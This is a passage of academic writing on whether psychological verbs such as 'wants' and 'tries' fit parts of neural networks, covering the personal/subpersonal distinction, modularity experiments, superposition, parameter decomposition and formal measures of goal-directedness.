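In 1969 Dennett distinguished explanations that concern people and their sensations and activities from explanations at the "sub-personal" level of brains and nervous systems. Hornsby (2000) reports in *Personal and sub-personal* that Dennett thought the idea was already implicit in Wittgenstein and Ryle.

Drayson relates it to the difference between horizontal and vertical explanation, which is familiar outside psychology. A horizontal explanation accounts for an event by earlier events, as when a window breaks because someone threw a stone. A vertical explanation accounts for a feature of a thing by its parts, as when the glass shatters in a certain way because of its molecular structure. Everyday explanations by beliefs and desires are horizontal, while subpersonal psychology is vertical but still applies psychological words to parts. The Open Encyclopedia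 of Cognitive Science gives the example of working memory, which a person uses in mental arithmetic. In Baddeley and Hitch's model, one component stores and rehearses speech-like sounds, another handles visual and spatial information, and a third coordinates the two.

A claim about a language model can take either form. "The model avoided 'love' because it was trying not to repeat itself" is horizontal, since it cites trying as a cause of one output. "The model is less likely to repeat a word because a late head lowers the word's score" is vertical. A measurement of the head supports the second claim, but it supports the first only if someone has also shown that the model as a whole tries to do anything. *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) recommends applying the distinction to individual descriptive statements before whole explanations. That suits technical papers, where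 the subject of the verb often changes from "the model" to "the head" within a paragraph.

Drayson also distinguishes the mereological fallacy, which concerns whether a concept is used correctly, from the homunculus fallacy, which concerns whether an explanation explains anything. A psychological verb can therefore be correctly applied to a part and still explain nothing.

The word "subpersonal" has acquired other meanings, which Drayson describes in a later survey, *The personal/subpersonal distinction*. Many philosophers use it for states that Stephen Stich called subdoxastic, such as the stored rules of grammar that a speaker follows but can't report or reason from. Others, whom she calls the Pittsburgh school, reserve psychological words for explanations that show an action to be rational. For them, a subpersonal explanation is physiological and contains no psychological words, which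 is nearly the opposite of what Dennett meant.

### Taking the verbs literally

Figdor's book *Pieces of Mind* (2018) defends literalism, the view that scientists who ascribe preferences or decisions to things like neurons can mean it literally, because scientific use has extended what the verbs literally cover. She therefore rejects both the charge of nonsense and Dennett's view that the verbs apply only in an attenuated sense. A standard example, mentioned in the encyclopedia, is the neuron that "prefers" lines at a certain angle, meaning that it responds most strongly to them. Bennett and Hacker hold that ordinary human behaviour fixes the criteria for preferring, while literalists think science can revise those criteria, as it has revised the criteria for being a fish. Drayson rejected literalism in a 2020 paper.

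If literalism is true, Bennett and Hacker's second premise fails, because the fit of a scientific model could then be grounds for applying a psychological verb, as behaviour is in their argument. But a model's fit cannot be enough by itself. A particle that drifts through a liquid, jostled at random, until it touches one of two walls obeys the same equation as a person in the drift-diffusion model, yet it decides nothing. A literalist can reasonably reply that the model applies only where the drifting quantity is evidence. But then someone must show separately that a quantity inside the neuron or the network is evidence about something, because the model's fit to the data doesn't show this.

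### Which whole does an attention head belong to?

Every version of the debate so far assumes that there is a whole, either a person or an animal, to which psychological verbs properly apply. For an attention head, at least three things could be that whole.

One candidate for the whole is the set of weights, the file of numbers that training produces. The head's matrices are literally part of this file. But the file does nothing until a computer runs it, so it meets none of the behavioural criteria and can no more want something than a printed recipe can.

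Another is the running model. GPT-2 Small can continue a text if a program repeatedly picks one of its predicted tokens. Bennett and Hacker would say that this is not enough, since they hold that computers do not even calculate. Calculating, they argue, requires a grasp of concepts and rules, and a slide rule gives correct results although nothing in it calculates. Their case is harder to make against newer language models that work as agents. Such a system can look for a missing file, find that the first candidate is wrong and open another, which is not very different from the girl looking for the cat. They could insist that the system is not alive, but then they would no longer be ruling it out because of its behaviour. The system that does the looking is also larger than the model, since the model only outputs text and other software carries out the commands.

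Philosophers disagree about how much a whole must be able to do before psychological verbs apply to it. According to the encyclopedia, some reserve the personal level for rational, reflective agents who can be held responsible, which would exclude infants as well as artificial systems, while most cognitive scientists would ascribe language competence to an AI system. One proposed test is integration. A person believes that oranges are not green if, among other things, he does not pick them when asked for green fruit, even if he has never thought about their color. By that test, there would be some reason to say that a model believes the Louvre is in Paris if the information affected not only how it completed a single sentence but also how it planned trips and corrected other people's mistakes.

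The third candidate is the character that a chat model presents, such as a polite assistant who says that it wants to help. The character's words can count as expressing a want. But the head is no more a part of the assistant than ink is a part of Hamlet. The same weights can also produce a villain in a story, so assigning the head to either character would be arbitrary. Harré's doubt about brains and persons applies much more strongly here.

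If none of the three meets the criteria, "the head wants to avoid repetition" is a mistake but not the mereological fallacy, because there is no whole to which the want properly belongs. Bennett and Hacker make this point about computers in general, arguing that psychological descriptions of them are wrong but don't confuse a part with a whole. Changing "the brain decided" to "she decided" corrects the error, but changing "the head wants" to "the model wants" does not. A writer who believes that no language model wants anything should therefore object equally to both uses of "wants", and should accept either if it is given a technical definition.

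If the running model does meet some of the criteria, the original fallacy becomes possible, either from whole to part or from part to whole. An agent's continued search for a file is no evidence that any of its heads wants the file. We also can't conclude that the model dislikes repetition just because one of its heads lowers the scores of repeated words.

### Sorting the verbs

The objection applies much more to some verbs used in interpretability research than to others. The second column of the table lists what would make each verb true of a component in a plain sense.

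| Verb | What would make it true of a component | How far the objection applies |
|---|---|---|
| moves, copies | Information from one position turns up at another | Not at all, because the verb is not psychological |
| suppresses, inhibits | The component lowers a score or weakens another component's effect | Hardly, since drugs also suppress coughs |
| detects | Its output is high when something is present and low otherwise | Very little, since smoke detectors do the same |
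| encodes, represents | One can work out a fact from its activity, and later components use it | Partly |
| cares about, decides | Its output depends on a certain difference, or a formula fixes an amount | Fully in the ordinary sense, not at all once defined |
| tries | It would reach the same result by other means if something blocked the first | Fully, unless the writer defines and tests it |
| wants, believes | It has an attitude that leads to different actions in different circumstances | Fully |

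"Detects" is harmless in itself, but it implies a standard of correctness, because a detector can give a false alarm. If a head labelled a duplicate-token detector also responds to two words that merely look alike, we can't tell from the label alone whether the head has made an error or the researchers have misnamed it. "Suppresses" is similarly ambiguous, because it can imply a motive, as when a lawyer suppresses evidence, or none, as when a medicine suppresses a cough. A reader may therefore attribute a motive to a component that is said to suppress something.

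Bennett and Hacker are stricter about "encodes" than most engineers would be. They argue that a code requires people who agree on its conventions, and that a brain contains information only as a tree trunk does, in the sense that someone else can derive facts from it. A researcher who can read the landmark in a sentence from a model's activations has so far shown only that the activations contain information in this sense. Trigg and Kalish (2011), in *Explaining How the Mind Works*, are more permissive. They let scientists call brain processes "computation" or "mental representation" as long as they mean conditions that enable a person to think, not thinking itself. This assumes that there is somebody who thinks, so one can't simply extend it to a network. The engineering sense of "encodes" in the table doesn't require a thinker, and experiments can establish that it applies by showing that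 later components use the information.

The verbs in the last two rows lead readers to expect far more than researchers usually measure. A person trying to open a jar will grip the lid with a cloth or run it under hot water if it sticks, and will stop once it opens. Someone who says that a head "tries" to prevent repetition could define "tries" by this pattern of switching methods after a failure and stopping after a success. The claim would then make sense even by Bennett and Hacker's standards, but it might well be false.

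## Finding out whether a network has separable parts

Researchers have to know what belongs to a part of a network before they can test whether that part tries to do something. Baseball's programmers decided this when they wrote the program, but in a trained network researchers have to draw the boundary themselves. They usually draw it around a unit the architecture already separates, such as a neuron or an attention head, but the computation may not divide at the same place.

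### Three meanings of "modular"

Researchers who call a network modular may mean that it contains groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. They may mean that a part is specialised, so that removing it spoils one job and leaves the others intact. Or they may mean that the network reuses a part, which does the same job wherever that job comes up. Baseball's search routine was specialised, and the program reused it to find first the days in July and then the days with eight teams.

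These properties need not occur together. For example, a firm's accountants may work in ten cities and do only accounts, while people who share an office may have unrelated jobs. A firm can also employ an accountant in every branch, each doing the same work.

A subagent is a part described as having preferences of its own within a larger agent. It would have to be specialised, since otherwise there would be no reason to ascribe the preference to the part rather than the whole network. It would also have to be reused across situations. When someone chooses a quiet flat, a quiet restaurant and a quiet train carriage, we speak of one preference because we assume that the same thing lies behind all three choices. A network with separate weights for each situation would have three habits that happened to agree, and changing one would not affect the others. Dense connections within the subagent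 matter less, because its pieces could be scattered through the network as long as they worked together. But density is the easiest of these three properties to measure, because it can be calculated from the weights alone.

### Clusters in the wiring

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated each network as a graph. The neurons (or channels, in convolutional networks) are its points, and the strength of the link between two of them is the absolute size of the weight that connects them. For a division of the network into groups X₁, …, X_k, they calculated the normalised cut:

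n-cut = Σᵢ (link strength from Xᵢ to the rest) / (total link strength of the neurons in Xᵢ).

Dividing this by k gives the average share of a group's link strength that leads out of the group. Finding the best grouping would take far too long, so they used an approximation called spectral clustering. It uses the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph to give each neuron coordinates, so that strongly linked neurons tend to lie close together. A standard algorithm then sorts the points into groups. The main experiments used 12 groups.

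The algorithm returns 12 groups for any network, and a few large weights can produce apparent clusters by accident. Filan and colleagues therefore also clustered 50 or 100 versions of each network with the weights shuffled within each layer. The table shows some of their results, converted to the average share of link strength that leaves a group. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and ImageNet is a large set of labelled photographs. Pruning removed 90% of the weights, dropout switches off random neurons during training, and an L₁ penalty pushes weights towards zero.

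| Network | Trained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| MNIST, dropout and pruning | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| MNIST, L₁ penalty and pruning | 83.9% | 22.7% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.4% | 34.9% |

All six ImageNet networks tested were more clusterable than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled versions. The difference is reliable, but for ResNet-50 it is half a percentage point. In VGG-16, nearly two thirds of the link strength still leaves the group. Small convolutional networks were less clusterable than their shuffled versions under most training conditions, and the L₁ penalty made the fully connected MNIST networks much less clusterable than their shuffled versions.

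The clusters also need not correspond to sensible subtasks. Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of pure noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, too many to memorise, the networks did not become more clusterable than their shuffled versions. With 3,000 images and no dropout, all ten networks memorised the labels and became about as clusterable as networks trained on real digits. Clusters therefore come with learning, but this can include learning arbitrary labels, a task with no natural subtasks.

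Researchers can force this kind of modularity. In one experiment, they randomly assigned the neurons to ten groups before training and weakened the initial weights between groups. After training and pruning on MNIST, only 48% of link strength ran between groups, compared with 77% in the shuffled versions, and accuracy did not fall. The method was much less effective in convolutional networks. Because the groups were assigned at random, finding them again after training is not evidence that the task of recognising digits divides in that way.

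### Masks that isolate a subtask

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, objected that clustering neurons can't show which functions the clusters perform. Two computations can also use the same neuron but different weights, in which case the neuron does little more than carry signals for both. Csordás and colleagues looked for the function first and then for the weights that implement it, in four steps.

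1. Train a network on the whole task and freeze its weights.
2. Choose a subtask, for example only the addition problems from a mixture of addition and multiplication.
3. Give every weight a switch that either keeps it or removes it. Train the switches, not the weights, to minimise the error on the subtask plus a penalty, α·Σᵢ lᵢ, where a higher lᵢ makes it more probable that weight i stays.
4. Test the surviving weights on the subtask and on other subtasks. Then invert the mask, so that only the removed weights remain, and test again.

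The switches have to be all-or-nothing, because a mask that could rescale the weights could teach the network something new.

In the arithmetic experiment, a network added or multiplied two numbers modulo 100, depending on an extra input that specified the operation. The masks for the two operations overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in between. With the addition mask in place, a simple feedforward network tended to add the numbers even when the extra input specified multiplication, which is fairly good evidence of specialisation.

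Each example in these experiments required only one of the two operations. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) asked in *Break It Down* whether networks also separate the steps of a single task. They showed an image network four pictures, each with two shapes. In three pictures one shape was inside the other and touching it, and the network had to pick the odd one out. It could have learned "inside" and "touching" as separate conditions, or learned a single template for the combination.

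The researchers trained a mask for "inside" and used two sets of test cases. In the first set, the odd picture failed only the "inside" condition, and in the second it failed only "touching". If the network handles the conditions separately, the weights the mask keeps should do better on the first set, and the network without those weights should do better on the second. The same design works for grammar, with the number of the subject (singular or plural) and the number of the verb as the two conditions.

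Most results went in the expected direction, both for the image network ResNet50 and for BERT-Small, a language model with four layers. Starting from a pretrained model made the separation more consistent in language but not in vision. Some results were weak. In a task that combined touching with the number of shapes, "touching" separated well but "number" did not. Lepori and colleagues describe the weights for "touching" as a small, modular subnetwork. But by their counts, the mask for "touching" kept more than 6 million weights in two of the three networks, while the masks for "number" in the same two kept fewer than 700,000. The ablation results are much stronger evidence that the "touching" subnetwork is modular than the counts are that it is small.

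### Specialised but not reused

Csordás and colleagues tested reuse by giving a network four numbers and having it output a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. The two sums are the same operation on the same range of numbers, so one adder could do both. A feedforward network can't use one adder for two sums at once, so they gave it one pair at a time. They also tested an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input over several steps and could have computed one sum after the other.

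The table gives the accuracy after they trained a mask on the first sum only.

| Weights kept | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| LSTM, all other weights | 2% | 100% |
| Feedforward, mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| Feedforward, all other weights | 20% | 94% |

Guessing would get 1% right, since there are 100 possible answers. The LSTM had learned addition twice, in two almost entirely separate sets of weights. Whether two computations shared weights depended more on whether they shared inputs and outputs than on whether they performed the same operation.

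Larger tasks gave similar results. The researchers trained a network on a series of scrambled versions of MNIST, freezing the weights that each version used. The network shared few weights between versions until it ran out of free ones. In another experiment, the researchers trained an LSTM to translate all kinds of commands, including ones like "jump twice", into sequences of moves. They then trained a mask on a set of commands in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The mask removed almost half of the output weights for the jump move, and the network then did badly on combinations such as "jump twice". Those combinations had relied on weights of their own, even though "twice" works the same way with every verb.

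Csordás and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is routing. To reuse an adder, a network must bring different numbers to it in the same format and send each result to a different place. Ordinary weights have to do this while also transforming the data. A transformer's design allows one kind of reuse by applying the same heads at every position in a text, but it does not automatically allow reuse between layers or between different kinds of task.

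Finding a specialised part in one situation is therefore weak evidence for claims about subagents in other situations. If a network handles a second situation with different weights, a drive found in the first may not exist there, even if the behaviour looks the same. The head in GPT-2 Small is better evidence of a part that works across situations than the LSTM's adders are, because it does the same job in very different texts.

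### Superposition

Learned masks select individual weights, but researchers more often draw boundaries around neurons or attention heads. Superposition makes these boundaries unreliable. A network has features in superposition when it represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions, so the features must share them.

A toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced shows how this is possible. It has to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then restore the list:

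x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose there are five features and only two numbers in the middle. Each column of the matrix W is then an arrow in a plane that represents one feature, and training can arrange the five arrows as a regular pentagon. If each arrow has length 1, an active feature reads as 1 in its own direction, about 0.31 in the two neighbouring directions and about −0.81 in the other two. A slightly negative b removes the false 0.31s, and ReLU removes the negative values. The arrangement works as long as few features are active at once. If two neighbours are active together, they interfere with each other.

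Neither of the two middle numbers represents a single feature. A researcher who ablated the first number would damage several features at once and might conclude that the number has a vague general role, when the model contains five precise features that do not correspond to individual numbers.

Networks can share neurons between computations as well as between stored features. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network with 50 neurons to compute yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for 100 separate inputs. The trained network shared neurons between functions, which worked better than giving 50 of the functions one neuron each and ignoring the rest. In a second version with two layers of 25 neurons, the network spread single functions over both layers. One can briefly describe how such a network computes a particular function, but not what a particular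 neuron does.

### Taking the weights apart

Braun and colleagues tried to find such functions by dividing up the weights themselves. They treated all the weights of a network as one long vector θ and looked for a set of vectors, called parameter components, that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

One parameter component can include small parts of many neurons in several layers. A network's weight vector can be written as a sum in endless ways, so attribution-based parameter decomposition trains the components to meet three conditions. They must add up to the original weights. On any given input, a few of them must be enough to reproduce the network's output; the method chooses these few by using gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. Each component must also be simple, meaning that its matrices read from and write to as few directions as possible.

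For the pentagon model, the correct decomposition is known to have five components, each with one column of W. The method found these components with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true columns, where 1 means an identical direction, but they were about 11% too short. Standard matrix factorisations such as singular value decomposition could not have found all five, because they yield at most two components for a matrix of this shape.

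The method also found components for the 100 functions that share 50 neurons. To check them, Braun and colleagues gave the network an input and removed half of the components at random. The output usually changed little if the component for the active input remained, but the error was large if that component was among those removed. Some components also partly computed a second function, more often in the two-layer version. The method was brittle, and the pentagon model needed a special adjustment.

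Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe two later versions. Both use smaller building blocks, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction within a single weight matrix:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ.

Both also set a stricter test for which pieces an input does not need. Removing those pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, should not change the output. Suppose two pieces have large effects that cancel each other. Removing both makes no difference, so a researcher who always removed them together would think neither was in use, but removing just one would change the output. Stochastic parameter decomposition tries random combinations of removals. Its successor, adversarial parameter decomposition, searches for the combinations that change the output most, so it is less likely to miss such pairs.

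Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, roughly half the size of GPT-2 Small. Many of the pieces had recognisable roles. For example, two of them together detect "it" followed by a linking verb such as "is". Pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. As a demonstration, they also hand-edited the part of the model involved in predicting emotions, with predictable effects.

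A description such as "this head suppresses repetition" may be inaccurate because a head may do only part of a job that several heads share, and may do parts of other jobs too. Copy suppression explains most of the direct effect of the head studied in GPT-2 Small, which justifies using that head as an approximate boundary. The rest of the effect could come from other computations in the same head.

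It is less clear how well the method can test whether a network has parts in the first place. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input, and they note in a footnote that this presupposes such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) treats parameter decompositions as non-unique without further constraints, and its method ties each piece of the weights to the features it reads or writes. They demonstrated the method on Qwen-3-8B, a much larger language model, and used it to recover mechanisms behind the well-known circuit that completes a sentence with the right person's name. If different constraints gave different pieces of the same model, a claim about what one piece "tries" to do would depend on the choice of method. A good test would be to decompose one model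 by several methods and see which pieces appear every time.

### How a false module arises

Searching for a module can create one, because a large network has so many weights that choosing which to keep is itself a way of training it. Lepori and colleagues showed this by running their whole procedure on untrained networks with random weights. They still found masks that performed one subtask and not the other. On that evidence alone, they could have reported a module for "inside" in a network that could not distinguish inside from outside.

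Removing the supposed modules showed that they were false. In a trained network with real modules, removing the "inside" weights leaves performance on "touching" largely intact. In the random image networks, removing the selected weights reduced performance to chance on every task. In the random language networks, the remaining weights often did better on the subtask whose supposed module had been removed. Three of the patterns in the trained image networks, including the one for "number" mentioned above, did not differ significantly from those in the random networks. Without that comparison, these three patterns would have looked like weak evidence for modules, when they provide none.

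Removing a large piece of a network can also mislead, because it may damage whatever is most fragile. A loss of accuracy on one subtask is therefore more informative if removing the same number of random weights from the same layers does not cause it. Csordás and colleagues used a related control when they looked for weights that an image classifier needs for only one class. They first trained a mask on all ten classes, to set aside weights that the network did not need at all, and then compared it with masks trained on nine. When the mask was trained without aeroplanes, the network labelled them as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. So the lost weights had helped to distinguish aeroplanes from similar pictures, but calling them an "aeroplane module" would overstate their role, because the network still recognised the blue background using other weights.

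Masks can also fail to reveal parts that are separate. Inverting a mask works well only when two functions use entirely different weights. If the functions share an essential first step, removing the weights for either one disables both, and researchers will miss any real specialisation in later steps. Researchers must also name the subtask in advance, so a network could consist of well-separated parts that nobody thought to look for.

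Sometimes a network's design suggests modules. In a mixture-of-experts language model, a routing step sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The experts are separate by construction, and it is easy to show when the model uses each one. But an expert may not specialise in anything people would recognise, and several experts may share the same specialty.

Suppose a researcher reports that a chat model has a separate part that refuses harmful requests. The weights in that part should still produce refusals when most of the others are removed, and removing only those weights should stop refusals without making the model worse at tasks such as translation or arithmetic. Removing the same number of random weights should not have that effect, and the same search in an untrained copy of the model should not find an equally convincing part. These results would show that the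 model has a specialised part for refusing the requests tested. To claim that a single part handles refusals more generally, the researcher would also have to show that the same weights are responsible when a request is in French or written as computer code. If each case depended on different weights, the model would have several refusal mechanisms, and a description of what "the part" wants would not refer to any single thing.

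## Testing a goal description of a part against a mechanical one

A researcher who has found a separable part that does the same job in many situations can describe it by a goal ("it keeps the model from repeating itself") or by a mechanism ("it lowers the score of an earlier word that the model is about to output"). Both descriptions will usually fit the behaviour that suggested them, so the researcher has to compare their predictions to choose between them.

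### Persistence and plasticity

Philosophers of biology faced a similar choice in the mid-twentieth century, when they tried to say what animals and self-guiding machines have in common. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, describe two criteria from that debate. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course towards some end after a disturbance. Plasticity is the ability to reach that end from different starting points or by different routes. R. B. Braithwaite proposed plasticity as the mark of goal-directed behaviour in 1953, and Ernest Nagel later used both criteria. A homing torpedo meets both because it can reach its target ship whether it is launched from the south or the west, and it turns back towards the ship if the noise of passing whales draws it aside.

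The standard objection to using persistence and plasticity as tests of goal-directedness is that a ball in a bowl can pass both. If pushed up the side, the ball rolls back to the bottom, so it is persistent. It is also plastic if plasticity only means reaching the same end from different starting points. It fails only if plasticity means finding another route when the usual one is blocked, because a ridge on the way down stops the ball even when it could reach the bottom by going around.

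Nagel excluded the ball for a different reason. He required a system of several parts that respond to changes in one another to correct deviations, as a torpedo's parts do when they turn its rudder. An attention head hardly meets this condition, because its matrices stay fixed while the model runs. Self-repair is a better candidate for persistence, since later components respond to the loss of an earlier one, but it needs separate evidence.

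Marvin Minsky applied the comparison to a part of a mind. In *7.9 Intentions*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, he describes Builder, a part that stacks blocks. If someone takes its blocks away, it takes them back, and if someone knocks its tower down, it builds another. It seems to want a tower, but all it does is keep finding blocks and putting them on top of other blocks, which Minsky thinks is not so different from what the ball does. Both descriptions of Builder predict the rebuilding. Their predictions would differ if someone gave it a finished tower. An agent that only wanted a tower would stop, while a routine that only stacks blocks would carry on.

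Lee and McShea measure persistence by how much more often than chance a thing moves towards its goal, and plasticity by how much longer its path is than a straight one as the starting distance grows. They tried both measures on bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and on a person following heat. But they designed the measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and deliberately set no minimum score for having a goal. The measures can therefore compare two such systems, but they can't determine whether a network part is goal-directed.

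### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, let a goal description compete directly with a mechanical one. A "device" in their sense is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An "agent" has a utility function, which is a numerical score for outcomes, and usually chooses the output that leads to the highest score. The observer lists candidate devices d and candidate utility functions u, and gives each a prior weight w. The two lists then assign these probabilities to the behaviour that the observer has seen:

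M_device = Σ_d w_d · P(outputs | inputs, d)

M_agent = Σ_u w_u · P(outputs | inputs, u)

If the observer considers agents and devices equally likely at the start, the probability that the system is an agent is

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

A vague hypothesis does badly under this formula, because it spreads its probability over many things that did not happen.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices could react only to the square in front and to the last move. Each agent aimed for one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent hypothesis was more than 900 times as probable as the device hypothesis. The agent hypothesis was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away.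 The device hypothesis was more probable when the triangle ran in circles.

In another trial the triangle moved along the walls and turned whenever it met one. The device hypothesis, with a rule like "when there is a wall in front, turn right", easily beat the goal hypotheses. But the only goals on the list were the four balloons, so the rule was never compared with the goal of avoiding walls, which weakens the result a little. That goal would probably have lost too, since a triangle could also avoid walls by pacing up and down in the open, and the goal gives no reason to expect one behaviour over the other.

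The choice of candidates can reverse the result. On one route, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device hypothesis explained this route better when each agent kept to a single goal, but the agent hypothesis explained it much better once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals. A researcher testing a network part could therefore get either result by making one list of candidates richer than the other.

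The comparison also depends on the prior weights. One natural choice is w = 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the description's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. For a thermostat, "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally long. For the policy network in the Go program AlphaGo, a mechanical description is mostly a huge list of parameters, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short but leaves out the work of finding good moves. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. If long computations count against devices but planning does not count against agents, everything may look like an agent, so they suggest an extra penalty for goals. "This head wants the text to sound natural" is short for the same reason, because "natural" stands for most of what a language model has to learn.

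### Changing what the outputs do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. They argue against definitions that consider only what a system actually does, including that of Orseau and colleagues. Their example is a rock that happens to be the right size and in the right place to block a pipe, but whose position would not change if the pipe were wider. They also argue that when a system has very few possible behaviours, describing it by a goal compresses almost nothing.

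Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Heading right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and heading left with probability 0.30. Now suppose the ice changes so that the mouse slips three times out of four. Heading left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that has had a chance to learn about the change will head left.

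The experimenter cuts some of the links to find out what the mouse wants. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If its choice no longer affects anything, it stops adapting altogether. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a procedure based on such experiments correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system.

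A thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Likewise, a trained policy generally fails, while the training process that produced it passes. According to Kenton and colleagues, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

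The corresponding experiment on the head in GPT-2 Small would insert a step that reverses the sign of the head's output, so that a vector that used to lower a word's score now raises it. If the head were trying to prevent repetition and could detect the change, it would start writing the opposite vector. But its output depends only on fixed weights and the vectors that reach it, and nothing later in the network feeds back to it within a single pass. It would write the same vector as before, which would now encourage repetition. Even after repeated words appeared in the text, the same weights would handle them in the same way. We can therefore tell without running the experiment that the trained head is not an agent by this test. A part of another network could pass if information about the effects of its outputs reached it and changed what it did next.

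### Better than a uniform guess

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the improvement in prediction that comes from assuming that a system pursues a given goal. For a single choice among n outputs, it is

MEG = max_β E[log π_β(output | input) − log(1/n)],

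where π_β(output | input) is proportional to exp(β · expected utility of the output).

π_β is an imagined goal-seeker, and β sets how reliably it chooses the better output. For each level of success, π_β is the most random policy that achieves that level, so modelling the system this way assumes only a goal and a degree of competence. The second term is a uniform guess. In a version of the mouse example without ice, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two outputs.

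The score is zero if the system can't affect the goal, and doubling the utilities does not change it. It is lower for goals that are easy to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues measured policies that were optimal for reaching a target region in a small grid world. The score was 37.8 when the region was one square and 16.8 when it was three, because more policies succeed at the easier task, which makes success weaker evidence of aiming. Since β can be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it. A high score for a part, with some word's logit as the utility, would therefore not show whether the part promotes or suppresses the word.

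Two other properties of the measure cause more trouble for network parts. Any deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own outputs if the observer allows a wide enough choice of utility functions. A head always produces the same vector from the same inputs, so it counts as maximally directed at producing that vector, which is true but uninformative. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system affects a distant target only through some nearer variables, it scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. A head affects the next word only through the residual stream after its layer, so it must score at least as high for goals about the residual stream's values as for goals about the next word. A high score for those values does not show that the head is directed at anything beyond them.

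A system's MEG score also applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can score very differently if an early difference takes them into different surroundings. They suggest combining MEG with interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues.

### Why beating chance is not enough

A uniform guess is a very weak competitor. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. A part has two possible outputs, A and B, and produces A in 90% of cases. According to a goal hypothesis, A serves the part's goal, and the hypothesis gives A a probability of 0.9 every time. Its average log-probability is

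0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325.

A coin flip gets ln 0.5 = −0.693, so the goal hypothesis gains 0.37 nats. A mechanical rule that uses the part's inputs predicts the right output 95% of the time, and gives its prediction a probability of 0.95. Its average is

0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05 = −0.199,

which is a gain of 0.49 nats.

| Description of the part | Gain over a coin flip (nats per case) |
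|---|---|
| "It produces A 90% of the time" | 0.37 |
| Goal hypothesis | 0.37 |
| Mechanical rule | 0.49 |

The first row shows that somebody who only counted the outputs would predict them as well as the goal hypothesis does. The mechanical rule does better than both, by about 0.127 nats per case, or 12.7 nats over 100 cases. If the two hypotheses started out equally probable and the cases are independent, the odds after 100 cases would typically be about 300,000 to 1 in favour of the rule.

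The rule may take longer to state than the goal hypothesis. If it needs 20 more bits, the weights that Orseau and colleagues describe put it 13.9 nats behind at the start, and it catches up after about 110 cases. A researcher could reasonably prefer the goal description for its brevity with fewer cases than that, but not with thousands.

### Inputs, outputs and environment

The three papers demonstrate their tests on grid worlds and causal diagrams, where it is clear what the system senses, what it does and what lies outside it. A researcher testing a part of a trained network has to specify all of this first. The table gives some of the options for the head in GPT-2 Small.

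| To specify | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The vectors that reach the head | The words of the text so far |
| Outputs | The whole vector that the head adds | Whether it lowers the score of a given word |
| Environment | The later layers and the scores for the next word | The later layers and all the text that the model goes on to write |
| Candidate goal | A low score for one word | Text without needless repetition |

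These choices affect the result. If the environment ends at the scores for the next word, the head's output can never affect its own later inputs. If the environment includes the text that follows, the output can affect those inputs through the words the model writes. MEG can also change when the output has two possible values instead of many. Calculating MEG requires running other policies in the same environment. For a head, this would mean replacing its output with alternatives and running the rest of the network. For their own test, Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that researchers can clearly measure and set, and that don't rule out each other's values by definition. The score of "love" and its rank among all the words would fail the last condition.

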